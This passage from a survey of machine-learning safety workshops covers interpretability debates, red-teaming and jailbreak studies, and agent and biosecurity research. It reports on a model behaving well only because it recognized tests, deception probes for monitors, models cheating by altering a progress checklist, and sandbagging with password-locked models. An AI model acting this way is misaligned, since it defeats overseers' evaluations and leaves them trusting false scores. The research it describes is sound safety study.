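Safety is less prominent in these texts than the organizers' affiliations might suggest. The words "safety" and "alignment" do not appear in the Vienna call. In its introduction, the organizers mentioned reliance on models in high-stakes situations and the need to address undesirable behavior. Their list of topics included jailbreaks and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear). But most of the questions would interest people who had never thought about risk. For example, the organizers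 asked how far the comparison with neuroscience holds, since researchers have found some types of neuron in brains before finding them in networks, and others in the reverse order.

The Vienna workshop is therefore a borderline case in any count of safety workshops. The San Diego workshop's website was more direct about safety, stating that poor understanding makes it difficult to detect "sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior." Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote in their abstract for Seoul that the lack of understanding causes significant problems for safety and for science. The journal survey, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), also gives both motives, greater assurance about AI systems and insight into the nature of intelligence. The same experiment often serves both, so researchers can pursue them together for a long time, but the two motives diverge when researchers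 have to decide what counts as progress.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the Seoul program around a disagreement between ambitious and pragmatic researchers. The ambitious ones want to understand networks completely, or nearly so, while the pragmatic ones want tools that help with a specific safety problem, whether or not the tools explain much.

Nanda, who had moved to the pragmatic side, gave two main examples in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In one, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in tests for misaligned behavior, but only because it recognized the tests. Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations on a prompt that mentioned a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt from an ordinary user, which gave them a vector that roughly stood for "this is a test". When they subtracted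 this vector while the model ran, it seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so they could again learn from its behavior. Nanda argued that this took a single subtraction and that years of work on reverse engineering had contributed nothing to it.

His other example was his own team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For the first half of that year, the team tried to improve autoencoders' scores for reconstructing a model's activations, and Nanda thought he had learned little from this. During those months, he and his co-organizers were also asking for papers on autoencoders for the Vienna workshop. The team then tried using autoencoders and found that they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected. Simple probes and steering vectors (directions added to the activations) worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to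 detect or change.

Nanda concluded from this that a research team should start from something that would help advanced AI go well, and then find a proxy task, a measurable problem in present models that resembles it. He still wanted people to follow their curiosity, but for about two weeks at a time, and then to test whether they had found anything true and useful. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he had become a convert to probes and that safety needs a portfolio of methods.

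Even simple tools may not help much, however. In a poster at ICML's Actionable Interpretability workshop, Avi Parrack, Carlo Attubato and Heimersheim tested probes for deception by comparing a monitor that reads only a model's text with one that also receives the probe's readings. The readings improved detection, but the researchers described the gain as weak, though encouraging.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay replying to the pragmatic turn, defends complete understanding as the goal. It argues, among other things, that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. The Claude case can illustrate this. Suppose the model misbehaves more after the researchers subtract the vector. The subtraction may have led the model to treat the test as a conversation with a real user, or it may have damaged something else, such as the model's general caution.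 The researchers couldn't tell which explanation is right from behavior alone, but they could if they knew how the model recognizes a test.

Researchers can rule out general damage by subtracting random vectors of the same length and checking that these don't have the same effect. A pragmatist would consider this control enough, but the chosen vector could also contain something related, such as suspicion of the user.

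The essay's main evidence of progress is that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that reproduce a model's behavior more exactly. It cites work on circuit sparsity, in which OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code, are small enough for a person to follow. But these models are less capable for their size, and the researchers had not managed to scale them up while keeping them understandable. The circuit in GPT-2 small is also limited evidence of progress, since it took 28 attention heads to explain one kind of sentence in a very small model, and 13% of the effect was still missing.

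Some researchers want even more than such circuits provide. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* describes a separate workshop, held in April, on using physics to get statistical guarantees about what a model can do and how it fails. Steinhardt made a similar request in 2016 for methods with performance guarantees.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post, objects to the standard by which the pragmatists judge research. It argues that if every method has to beat a simpler alternative on a practical task, work that mainly produces understanding will disappear. This is a real risk for young methods, which often start out worse than established ones. But the pragmatists did not invent the standard, since the Vienna call had already asked for cases in which mechanistic interpretability wins a "fair fight" against simpler methods.

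If the dangerous failures of future models resemble something researchers can measure now, proxy tasks are the faster way to find out what works, and so far the evidence from such tasks favors simple methods. But to build a probe for deception, someone must first suspect deception and collect examples of it. More ambitious methods may still help with failures no one suspects, because in Nanda's own results autoencoders did best when the researchers did not know what they were looking for.

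## 2024 and 2025: workshops on red teaming and trustworthy language models

Red teaming means attacking a model to see whether it behaves dangerously, which researchers can do without understanding the network's internals. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on red teaming in December 2024. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the three conferences also hosted five broader workshops with words such as "safe", "secure", "reliable" and "trust" in their titles.

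| Workshop | Organizers | Central topic | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models, ICLR, May 11, 2024 | Yisen Wang, Ting Wang, Jinghui Chen, Chaowei Xiao, Jieyu Zhao, Nanyun Peng, Yulia Tsvetkov, Anima Anandkumar | Attacks on language models, privacy, reliability | not listed |
| Next Generation of AI Safety, ICML, July 26, 2024 | Ahmad Beirami, Alex Beutel, Beyza Ermis, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Ian Kivlichan, Preethi Lahoti, Aleksander Madry, Shibani Santurkar, Adina Williams | Safeguards for the next AI products | 76 |
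| Red Teaming GenAI, NeurIPS, December 15, 2024 | Nil-Jana Akpinar, Valeriia Cherepanova, Niv Cohen, Bo Li, Avital Shafran, Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang, James Zou | Finding failures by attack | 38 |
| Safe Generative AI, NeurIPS, December 15, 2024 | Dianbo Liu, Ling Pan, Tailin Wu, Bonaventure Dossou, Emmanuel Bengio, Yilun Du, Dinghuai Zhang, Yoshua Bengio | Risks of models that generate text and images | about 170 |
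| Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications, ICLR, April 28, 2025 | Micah Goldblum, Ramasuri Narayanam, Bang An, Soumyabrata Pal, Martin Pawelczyk, Hima Lakkaraju, Shiv Saini | Guardrails, explanation, regulation | 99 |
| Reliable ML from Unreliable Data, NeurIPS, December 6, 2025 | Andrew Ilyas, Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra, Manolis Zampetakis | Missing, corrupted or manipulated data | not listed |

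The last column counts the papers in each conference program. The programs give no submission totals, so the acceptance rates are unknown. But ICLR's *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* (2025) has a talk labeled Paper 121. If the organizers numbered papers as they came in, they received at least 121 and accepted at most 82% of them.

### Red Teaming GenAI

The organizers of NeurIPS's *Red Teaming GenAI* workshop came mostly from research on security and robustness. Bo Li had helped run the security workshops of 2017 and 2021, and Yisen Wang had organized *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* seven months earlier. In their abstract, the organizers asked how to identify a new system's risks before its use harms anyone.

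The organizers of the Red Teaming GenAI workshop (2024) explained on its site that fixed benchmarks go out of date because developers tailor their models to them while researchers keep finding new ways to make the models fail. For example, a model that has learned to refuse the 500 forbidden requests in a public test set may still comply with one that isn't in the set. The organizers also especially emphasized quantitative evaluation, which is hard to combine with red teaming because a fair comparison requires giving two models the same test, and an attacker who adapts to each model gives them different ones.

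The flaws they had in mind were security holes, harmful or discriminatory output, privacy breaches and copyright violations. A person can provoke all of these in a product already on sale, and none requires a model with aims of its own.

Seven invited speakers took part. Danqi Chen spoke on simple failures in generative models and how to fix them, Niloofar Mireshghallah on how models leak private information that they do not repeat word for word, and Max Kaufmann on red teaming in government. Jonas Geiping gave a talk titled "When do adversarial attacks against language models matter?" The other speakers were Andy Zou, Vitaly Shmatikov and Gowthami Somepalli. Li joined Roei Schuster, Yaron Singer and Alex Tamkin on the panel.

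Sorted by title, the 38 papers look like this:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making models misbehave, by hand or automatically | 21 |
| Memorized data, privacy, copyright and unlearning | 7 |
| Red teaming practice and lists of vulnerabilities | 4 |
| Bias and toxic language | 2 |
| Deceptive reasoning and hidden messages | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

Several papers in the largest group were about automating the testing, usually by training one language model to write test inputs for another. A tester rewarded only for exposing flaws tends to find one and repeat it, so developers may learn of only one problem from a thousand successful tests. Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), therefore gave the tester extra reward for inputs unlike those it had already tried.

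The tester also needs a judge, usually another model, to classify the target's replies as harmful or harmless. Goodfellow's 2017 objection applies here too. A tester that maximizes the judge's score may find replies that the judge misclassifies as harmful, so people still have to read a sample of the replies.

### What attacks show about an evaluation

A published failure rate depends on how hard somebody tried. Suppose a model gives in to 1% of attempts to make it misbehave, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

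1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 1% for one attempt, about 18% for 20 and about 63% for 100. The low figure describes a casual user, and the high one somebody with a free afternoon.

The attackers in an evaluation may also be weaker than real ones. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested defenses that had held automated, single-message attacks to success rates below 10%. Experienced human testers, who held whole conversations with the defended models, succeeded more than 70% of the time on requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The published collection has 2,912 messages from 537 successful conversations, an average of about 5.4 messages each.

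This is strong evidence that the earlier figures were too optimistic, but the attackers were people instead of programs and also had several messages instead of one, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change mattered. A developer deciding whether to invest in better automated testers or in defenses that follow a whole conversation would need to measure the two effects separately.

Other papers suggest that success rates can also exaggerate the danger. In *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) pointed out that researchers had tested different attacks under different conditions. They set common limits on how much computing an attacker could use and how far the input could differ from normal text. Under these limits, attacks on recent safety-trained models succeeded less often than earlier papers had reported.

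A successful attack may also produce nothing useful. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues examined this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), one of eight papers that the Building Trust organizers chose for talks. The difficulty is that researchers can't readily grade a model's instructions for making a weapon. Nikolić and colleagues got around it by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as math problems. They then applied eight existing jailbreaks and checked the answers on five sets of questions. Their measure is the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

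jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If a model solves 90 of 100 problems normally and 45 when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 50%. The highest reported tax on math was 92%, which would leave this model with about seven correct answers. An evaluation that only checks whether the model refused would still have rated that attack fully successful.

The jailbreak tax varied widely between attacks, however, so developers cannot assume that a jailbroken model is harmless. It is also unclear how well math problems stand in for dangerous requests, because one wrong step ruins a proof, while advice on how to harass someone can be partly wrong and still do harm.

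Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Rylan Schaeffer and 15 colleagues looked for images that would jailbreak one vision-language model (a model that takes pictures as well as text) and then work on others. They tested more than 40 models and found almost no images that transferred. They gave a talk on this at Red Teaming GenAI, and SoLaR's *List of accepted papers* shows it as a talk the day before. The result is reassuring for companies that keep their models' weights secret, since an attacker would have to develop the images on a different model. But it covers only one family of attacks, and somebody may find another that transfers.

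Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of protecting Go programs from the kind of opponent that had beaten the program KataGo in 2022. Their study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), was one of the 76 papers at Next Generation of AI Safety. Some of the defenses stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood a new opponent that the researchers trained against the defended program. Defenses for language models likewise need to be tested against attackers who know about them. Most benchmarks don't include such attacks because they were written before the defense existed.

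### The practitioners' complaints

Much of this research comes from universities and laboratories, and people who protect real products often cannot use it directly. In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) took the practitioners' perspective, complaining that interest in attacks on generative AI was growing at universities while practitioners had little guidance on assessing and reducing the risk. Most of the 13 authors worked at IBM Research, including Kush Varshney, who had helped found ICML's interpretability workshops in 2016.

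According to Attack Atlas, red teaming goes wrong partly because attacks are hard to match with the defenders' work, which the paper calls blue teaming. A company may learn that its chatbot failed 40 tests without learning whether these were 40 problems or one, or which of its defenses should have caught them. The paper provides a framework for sorting attacks that consist of a single input, so that a team can see which types it has tested and which it has missed. The framework leaves out longer conversations, where Li and colleagues' attacks succeeded, so a team that used nothing else could test every type in it and still miss one of the more serious weaknesses.

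Defenders also have trouble finding out whether a defense works. At Safe Generative AI that day, ten of the same authors gave a talk on *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2024), which compared 15 guardrails, the filters that screen what goes into or comes out of a model. It found that a guardrail could do well against one style of attack and badly against another. On the available test data, some simple filters handled unfamiliar attacks about as well as much more elaborate ones. This may mean that the elaborate filters are not worth the added complexity, or that the test data are too easy to show the difference.

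Microsoft's red team had more experience with products than anyone else at the workshop. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues described eight lessons from testing more than 100 products. They tried to imitate real attacks on the whole product, not only on the model inside it. For example, a bank's assistant may use a model that scores perfectly on a benchmark of offensive language. That benchmark doesn't test whether a customer can get the assistant to reveal another customer's balance, which depends on how the bank connected the model to its records. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that red teaming is not the same as benchmarking, that automation widens coverage but cannot replace human judgment, and that securing a system is never finished.

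They also acknowledged a healthy skepticism about whether red teaming works. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues had made the skeptics' case at a conference on AI and ethics the same year in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "security theater". They noted that companies and regulators relied on red teaming without an agreed definition of it. A US presidential order had endorsed it without making clear which kinds of bad behavior it should catch. A company can therefore truthfully say it has red-teamed its model after hiring five people for a week and fixing the problems they find.

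Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the paper, spoke at another NeurIPS 2024 workshop, on adversarial machine learning, about how to get valid and reliable results. There had been some progress outside academic conferences. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) reports that the organizers of that year's exercise at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, had moved from hunting for single prompts toward a realistic, more procedural evaluation. CSET still considered how to do red teaming an open question.

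Skeptics object less to red teaming itself than to what people infer from it. Developers learn something definite when a red team finds a way to make a model cause harm, but when it finds none, the value of the result depends on who tried, for how long and with what access. Companies that report finding nothing should report these details too.

### What "trustworthy" covers

The organizers of the broader workshops used "trustworthy" and "safe" for nearly the same list of problems. The calls for three of them can be compared topic by topic. The site of Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models (ICLR, 2024) lists eleven topics, the Safe Generative AI *Call for Papers* lists ten, and *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* (ICLR, 2025) lists eight.

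| Meaning | Secure and Trustworthy LLMs | Safe Generative AI | Building Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and ownership of data | Privacy leakage, copyright, plagiarism | Privacy and security risks | Unlearning |
| Factual accuracy | Fact verification | Overconfidence | Truthfulness, error correction |
| Fairness | Toxic speech | Biased content, fairness | Fairness |
| Resistance to attack | Backdoors, adversarial attacks | Adversarial attacks | Robustness, guardrails |
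| Explanation | Interpretability | none | Explainability |

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, which is a privacy problem. It is hard to tell when a model has memorized a text, because a user can make it output any sentence by typing the sentence in and asking for a copy. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a talk at Red Teaming GenAI, proposed searching for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce the text exactly, then dividing the length of the text by the length of that prompt. If a 12-word prompt produces a 60-word paragraph, the ratio is 5, and the other 48 words must have come from the model. If the shortest prompt has 80 words, the ratio is 0.75 and there is no evidence of memorization. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so a low ratio is weaker evidence against memorization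 than a high ratio is for it.

Work on accuracy often concerned whether a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Benedict Tjandra and colleagues trained models to decline questions they would probably get wrong, using semantic entropy, the measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar had presented at the 2022 ML Safety workshop. On fairness, Ananya Malik and colleagues gave a talk at Safe Generative AI about whether a language model's judgment of hate speech changes with the speaker's ethnicity.

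Explanation can conflict with the other aims. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan may not want to reveal its model, but without seeing the model, the applicant can't tell whether the explanation describes the one the bank used. Chhavi Yadav and colleagues addressed this problem at the Building Trust workshop with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing why. Trustworthiness therefore covers several separate properties. A model can leak no data and still be biased, so a company that compares two models has to say which property it means.

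### How much concerned harm from capable models

None of the 29 topics in these three calls is about a system that pursues a goal its designers did not intend, deceives them or avoids their control. The closest is safe exploration, in the Safe Generative AI call. Part of the work on "trustworthy" models does address harm from capable models, but mostly harm from people misusing them. Resistance to attack, for example, matters more as models learn more, because an attacker gains little by jailbreaking a model that knows little chemistry.

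The Next Generation of AI Safety workshop aimed to improve the "safety and alignment of state-of-the-art AI systems as they are deployed" (ICML, 2024). A 2025 ICML workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models included a question about assessing harmful capabilities (ICML).

For NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI Workshop* (2024), the organizers began by saying that many researchers believe AI could endanger human society, especially if it becomes smarter than people. However, the key concerns they then listed, and asked for papers on, were biased content, privacy, attacks and overconfidence. The first two speakers were Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who had both warned publicly about losing control of AI. Of the nine short talks in the afternoon, one was about deception and most of the others were about filters, attacks, toxicity and bias.

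The posters had a similar balance. Judging by their titles, about a dozen of the roughly 170 posters at NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI* workshop (7%) dealt with reward hacking, deception, collusion between models, supervision of stronger models by weaker ones, or related topics. In one, Leo McKee-Reid and colleagues let models such as GPT-4o attempt a task repeatedly and reflect on their scores. Some began to cheat, for instance by altering the checklist that recorded their progress, although nobody had trained them to.

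The talk on deception was by Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio, which had won a prize at the ML Safety workshop two years earlier. Their paper, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), builds on findings that empathetic people process their own experiences and other people's in partly the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to make its internal activations more alike when it read about itself and when it read about someone else. The idea is that a model must keep its own point of view separate from another's to mislead anyone.

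To test this, they told the model that a burglar was asking which of two rooms held the more valuable object. Before the change, Mistral-7B, a small open model, sent the burglar to the wrong room 73.6% of the time. Afterwards it did so 17.2% of the time, with no measured loss of general ability. The effect is large for a simple intervention, but many people would want an assistant to mislead a burglar, so the scenario measures honesty rather than good behavior. The training may also have taught the model to answer questions of this form directly, and a model that deceives its developers to reach some goal of its own might not respond in the same way.

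### Back to unreliable data

*Reliable ML from Unreliable Data* (NeurIPS, 2025), held in San Diego, was the closest of the six to the first workshops of 2016. On its site, the four organizers asked how to build reliable systems when data are missing, corrupted or strategically manipulated. They wanted solutions that were both principled and practical. Steinhardt had asked for principled approaches to similar problems nine years earlier.

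Missing data can be as misleading as false data. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on 1,000 loan applications, grants 600 and sees 90% of those borrowers repay. It never learns what the other 400 would have done. The true repayment rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the 400 would have repaid, to 94%, if all of them would have. More loans under the same policy will make the 90% estimate more precise but won't narrow this range. To narrow it, the bank must either assume something about the people it refused or grant a few loans at random.

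Strategic manipulation makes this worse, since applicants who work out what the model rewards will change their applications. The organizers grouped jailbreaks with this kind of gaming. Two of them, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, had co-written a paper for Next Generation of AI Safety with Singer, the panelist from Red Teaming GenAI. The invited speakers included Surbhi Goel and Steve Hanneke, who work on learning theory. Every paper got at least two reviews. The organizers did not bring back value learning, the heading that had linked the 2016 workshops to Aligned AI. By 2025, people who wanted to work on it had several other workshops to choose from.

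### Did the broad label help?

The argument for a broad label is that it attracted people who would not have attended a workshop on existential risk. ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* includes papers by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, known for her research on implicit bias, and the legal scholar Sandra Wachter. It also includes papers by Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been at the alignment workshops from the start. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, co-wrote a paper on copyright for Red Teaming GenAI, and Dan Boneh, another cryptographer, had a paper at Building Trust. Safety research needs expertise from these fields because some of its questions, such as whether a model has copied a book, are partly legal.

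Authors might still have submitted papers if these workshops had focused on existential risk. The 2022 ML Safety workshop offered prizes for discussing existential risk and still accepted 133 papers, more than Red Teaming GenAI and Next Generation of AI Safety combined. But its abstract didn't mention extinction, so many authors may have treated it as a broad workshop too.

Poster counts also overstate how many people a label attracts. Five of the 38 papers at Red Teaming GenAI were also on the program of Safe Generative AI, held the same day, and a sixth closely resembled a paper there by almost the same authors. At least three papers from Safe Generative AI appeared again at Building Trust four months later. Non-archival rules allow this, so adding up the table at the start of this section counts some studies two or three times.

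The broad label arguably made "safety" mean too little. The Safe Generative AI program included posters on summaries for sponsored search results and on a collection of questions about heart scans. One of the eight talks at Building Trust was about helping language models understand parts of words. These may be good papers, and reliability in medicine matters, but it is hard to name a safety problem that the work on search advertising would solve. The tentative deadline for Safe Generative AI was October 2 and authors were to hear on October 9, which left reviewers one week to judge all the submissions and little time to be strict.

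The organizers seem to have overlooked similar workshops. They wrote in their abstract that no workshop had focused on the safety of generative AI in the past two years, but SoLaR had met in December 2023 and Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models in May 2024, and NeurIPS held Red Teaming GenAI on the same day as theirs. They may have meant that the others covered only language models, whereas theirs included image generators and scientific uses. Even so, the oversight suggests that the field's labels make related workshops hard to recognize.

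On balance, the evidence favors a broad workshop label for problems that the different groups already share, especially attacks and defenses. Security researchers wrote most of the papers on these, and their results matter to anyone worried about misuse of more capable models. Research on deception or unintended goals benefited much less from the label. It reached a large audience, but few of the people who came for other reasons submitted work on it.

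The later history of Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models suggests that this can change. Four of its eight organizers took it to KDD, a data mining conference, in August 2026. None of the workshop's eleven topics mentioned alignment in 2024, but two of the seven in KDD's *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) do, one on value alignment and control and the other on the safety of agents. The organizers of AI4GOOD, a 2026 ICML workshop on trustworthy AI, instead widened the label beyond safety. According to ICML (2026), they wanted to bring safety researchers together with people who work on governance and on AI for social good, because a model that avoids harmful output does not necessarily benefit the public.

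## 2024 to 2026: workshops on agents, biosecurity and technical governance

The organizers of AI4GOOD broadened what counted as safety, but other organizers limited their workshops to one kind of system or one kind of harm. The most popular choice was agents, which carry out a task over many steps, for example by clicking through websites or running code. An agent that misunderstands a request may send an email or delete files before the user can step in, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer.

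| Workshop | Conference | Organizers |
|---|---|---|
| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | NeurIPS, December 15, 2024 | Alexander Pan, Kimin Lee, Bo Li, Karthik Narasimhan, Dawn Song, Isabelle Barrass |
| Technical AI Governance | ICML, July 19, 2025 | Ben Bucknall, Lisa Soder, Carlos Mougan, Siddharth Swaroop, Fazl Barez, Anka Reuel, Michael Osborne, Robert Trager |
| Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI | NeurIPS, December 6, 2025 | Mengdi Wang, Le Cong, Amrit Singh Bedi, Alvaro Velasquez, Zaixi Zhang, Ruofan Jin, Souradip Chakraborty, and three student organizers |
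| Agents in the Wild | ICLR, April 26, 2026 | Nicholas Crispino, Ruoxi Jia, Kyle Montgomery, Yujin Potter, Vincent Siu, Dawn Song, Chenguang Wang, Zhun Wang |
| Technical AI Governance Research, second edition | ICML, July 10, 2026 | Lisa Soder, Kevin Wei |
| Failure Modes in Agentic AI | ICML, July 10, 2026 | Manling Li, Zihan Wang |
| Agents in the Wild, second edition | ICML, July 11, 2026 | Xinyun Chen, Wenbo Guo, Kyle Montgomery, Yiyou Sun, Yizhou Sun, Jianhong Tu, Chenguang Wang, Zhun Wang |
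| Agents in the Wild, third edition | NeurIPS, December 2026 | not listed |

### The first workshop on safe agents

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, ran the 2024 workshop on agents. The workshop received 51 submissions and accepted 34, according to the center's *AISN #45* (2024), although the program in NeurIPS's *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* lists only 27 papers. NeurIPS held the Red Teaming GenAI and Safe Generative AI workshops on the same day, and Bo Li helped organize the agents and red-teaming workshops.

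Some of the papers were about agents. Rogerio Bonatti and colleagues tested systems that operate a Windows computer, and Giorgio Piatti and colleagues studied whether groups of agents use up a shared resource. Others had little to do with agents. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, presented their unsuccessful search for image jailbreaks that transfer between models, their third workshop presentation of the work in two days.

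Tu Trinh, Mohamad Danesh, Khanh Nguyen and Benjamin Plaut worked on agents that learn the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent can earn full reward by running right, and it will run past the coin once somebody moves it. Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its results. But when the method relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. It had probably never learned to represent the coin, so its internal state could not reflect that the coin had moved. Kosoy's 2019 agent also asked for help, but her proof assumed that the agent's hypotheses already included a correct description of the world.

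Two other papers dealt with sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Teun van der Weij and colleagues got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail questions about dangerous knowledge while answering harmless ones normally, simply by instructing them to. They also trained models to hide such knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. A regulator who relied on the scores would think these models knew little. One of the tests was WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that the Center for AI Safety had developed.

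Cameron Tice and colleagues proposed detecting sandbagging by adding random noise to the model's weights. Suppose each question has four possible answers, so that guessing gives 25%. A model that scores 70% without sandbagging will drop toward 25% as the noise increases. A sandbagging model that scores 25% may rise to, say, 45%, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it destroys the model's ability to answer. A rise is therefore a strong warning sign, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that a model isn't sandbagging, especially since the researchers had told or trained the models they tested to sandbag. A model that came to sandbag by itself might do so in a way that noise does not disrupt.

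### Three editions of Agents in the Wild

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety organized a NeurIPS social with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that included a half-hour panel on agents. In 2026, all three conferences accepted an edition of the workshop Agents in the Wild. The website for the first edition, ICLR (2025), lists twelve topics, including alignment, security, fairness and the computing infrastructure that agents run on.

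ICLR's *Agents in the Wild* describes that workshop as the "first dedicated venue" for the safety, security and trustworthiness of agents in the wild. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 workshop, which Song also helped organize. By "in the wild" the organizers may have meant agents already in real use, but the systems that Bonatti and colleagues tested in 2024 operated ordinary software. A second workshop on hallucinations and reliability, with nearly the same name, met in Rio de Janeiro on the same day, according to ICLR's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2025).

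The first edition received 235 submissions, 4.6 times as many as the 2024 workshop. Interest in agents had clearly grown, although the wide choice of topics probably also helped. In the call for the second edition, ICML (2026), the organizers also gave a figure of over 800 attendees for the first, but this was a forecast. ICML had accepted the second edition by April 1, more than three weeks before the first one met. So when the organizers told ICML that they were building on a successful workshop, that workshop had received submissions but had not yet taken place.

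Neu and Paquette, who chose ICML's workshops that year, wrote that they decided case by case whether to invite an earlier team back or give the topic to a new one. The returning team kept the same twelve topics, and three of its eight members had organized the first edition. It made decisions on papers two weeks after the submission deadline, compared with 24 days for ICLR.

The organizers' description of the danger changed between editions. In the abstract for the first, they wrote in general terms about agents that make irreversible decisions. In ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, they named OpenAI's Operator, which can use a web browser to book a trip, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They wrote that agents like OpenClaw now enable communities made up only of agents, which interact with minimal human oversight, and that this amplifies existing vulnerabilities and creates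 new ones. In NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, they wrote that the risks "are no longer hypothetical", without naming an incident.

### Errors that build up

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Manling Li and Zihan Wang devoted Failure Modes in Agentic AI to such failures. They listed errors that cascade through a task, tools that stop working when an interface changes, unreliable memory, poor recovery from mistakes, and training that narrows an agent's behavior to a few templates.

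In their abstract on ICML's program, the organizers asked for a precise definition of each failure, the smallest reproducible situation that triggers it, a comparable test that examines the agent's steps as well as the outcome, and a fix that others can verify. They also welcomed strong negative results.

Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong day and a hotel to match. A test that checks only whether the agent booked a trip would count this as a success. A researcher who reads the record of the agent's steps may find that it took the date from an advertisement on the page. The researcher would then define the failure as copying a date from the wrong part of a page, and the trigger as a page with just two dates on it. The researcher can then test a fix on that page.

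Another ICML workshop, on statistical methods for uncertainty in agents, invited work on combining limits on the risk of each step into a limit for the whole task. The simplest way is to add the limits for each step. If each of 50 steps fails with a probability of at most 0.1%, the whole task fails with a probability of at most 5%, even if the failures are related. At 2% per step the sum is 100%, which guarantees nothing, so the method is most useful for agents that are already very reliable.

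By December 2026, 23 of the 102 workshop titles that NeurIPS announced included "agent" or "agentic". Only one of these, the third Agents in the Wild, also included "safety". A few others, such as Who Verifies the Agents? in Sydney and the Workshop on Evaluation of Interactive Agents in Atlanta, are about closely related problems. In the call for another Sydney workshop, ACL's *The First Workshop on Interpreting Agent Behavior* (2026), the organizers noted that commercial agents now run for hours or even days, planning, recovering from errors and coordinating with other agents. They want to study this behavior much as researchers study human behavior, and to study how people respond to it.

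### Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI

Some generative models learn from DNA or protein sequences as language models learn from text, and can propose new sequences. This may help someone design a medicine or a toxin. The organizers of the NeurIPS workshop in San Diego, who worked mostly on AI and biology, called the subject "dangerously underexplored" in their overview, *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025), and wrote that most generative tools lack built-in safeguards. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and the geneticist George Church.

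They gave no figures for this gap. It is more plausible for tools that design sequences than for chatbots, because the Center for AI Safety and others had been measuring chatbots' knowledge of dangerous biology for more than a year. The program also suggests that the field is small. *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) lists 38 papers, and at least three of them, including one of the six given as talks, came from the organizers' own teams.

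Judging by their titles, only about nine of the papers proposed a safeguard. Another 21 attacked models or measured how dangerous they are, five made arguments about risk or policy, and three had no obvious connection to biosecurity. The safeguards apply at different stages of a model's life cycle.

The earliest safeguard in a model's development is to keep dangerous material out of its training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this for language models whose weights anyone can download. A company can put a filter in front of a model it runs itself, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter off. The models trained without the material resisted later attempts to teach it to them much better than models with the usual safeguards did, with no detectable loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so O'Brien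 and colleagues recommended combining the method with other defenses. Doni Bloomfield and colleagues wrote about protecting sensitive pathogen data, which matters because users can train a model further on whatever data they can get.

After training, developers can try to remove what a model has learned. A. Banerjee and colleagues gave a talk on erasing dangerous concepts from diffusion models for biology, which generate a molecule by gradually refining random noise. F. Sondej and colleagues presented a more robust form of unlearning for language models.

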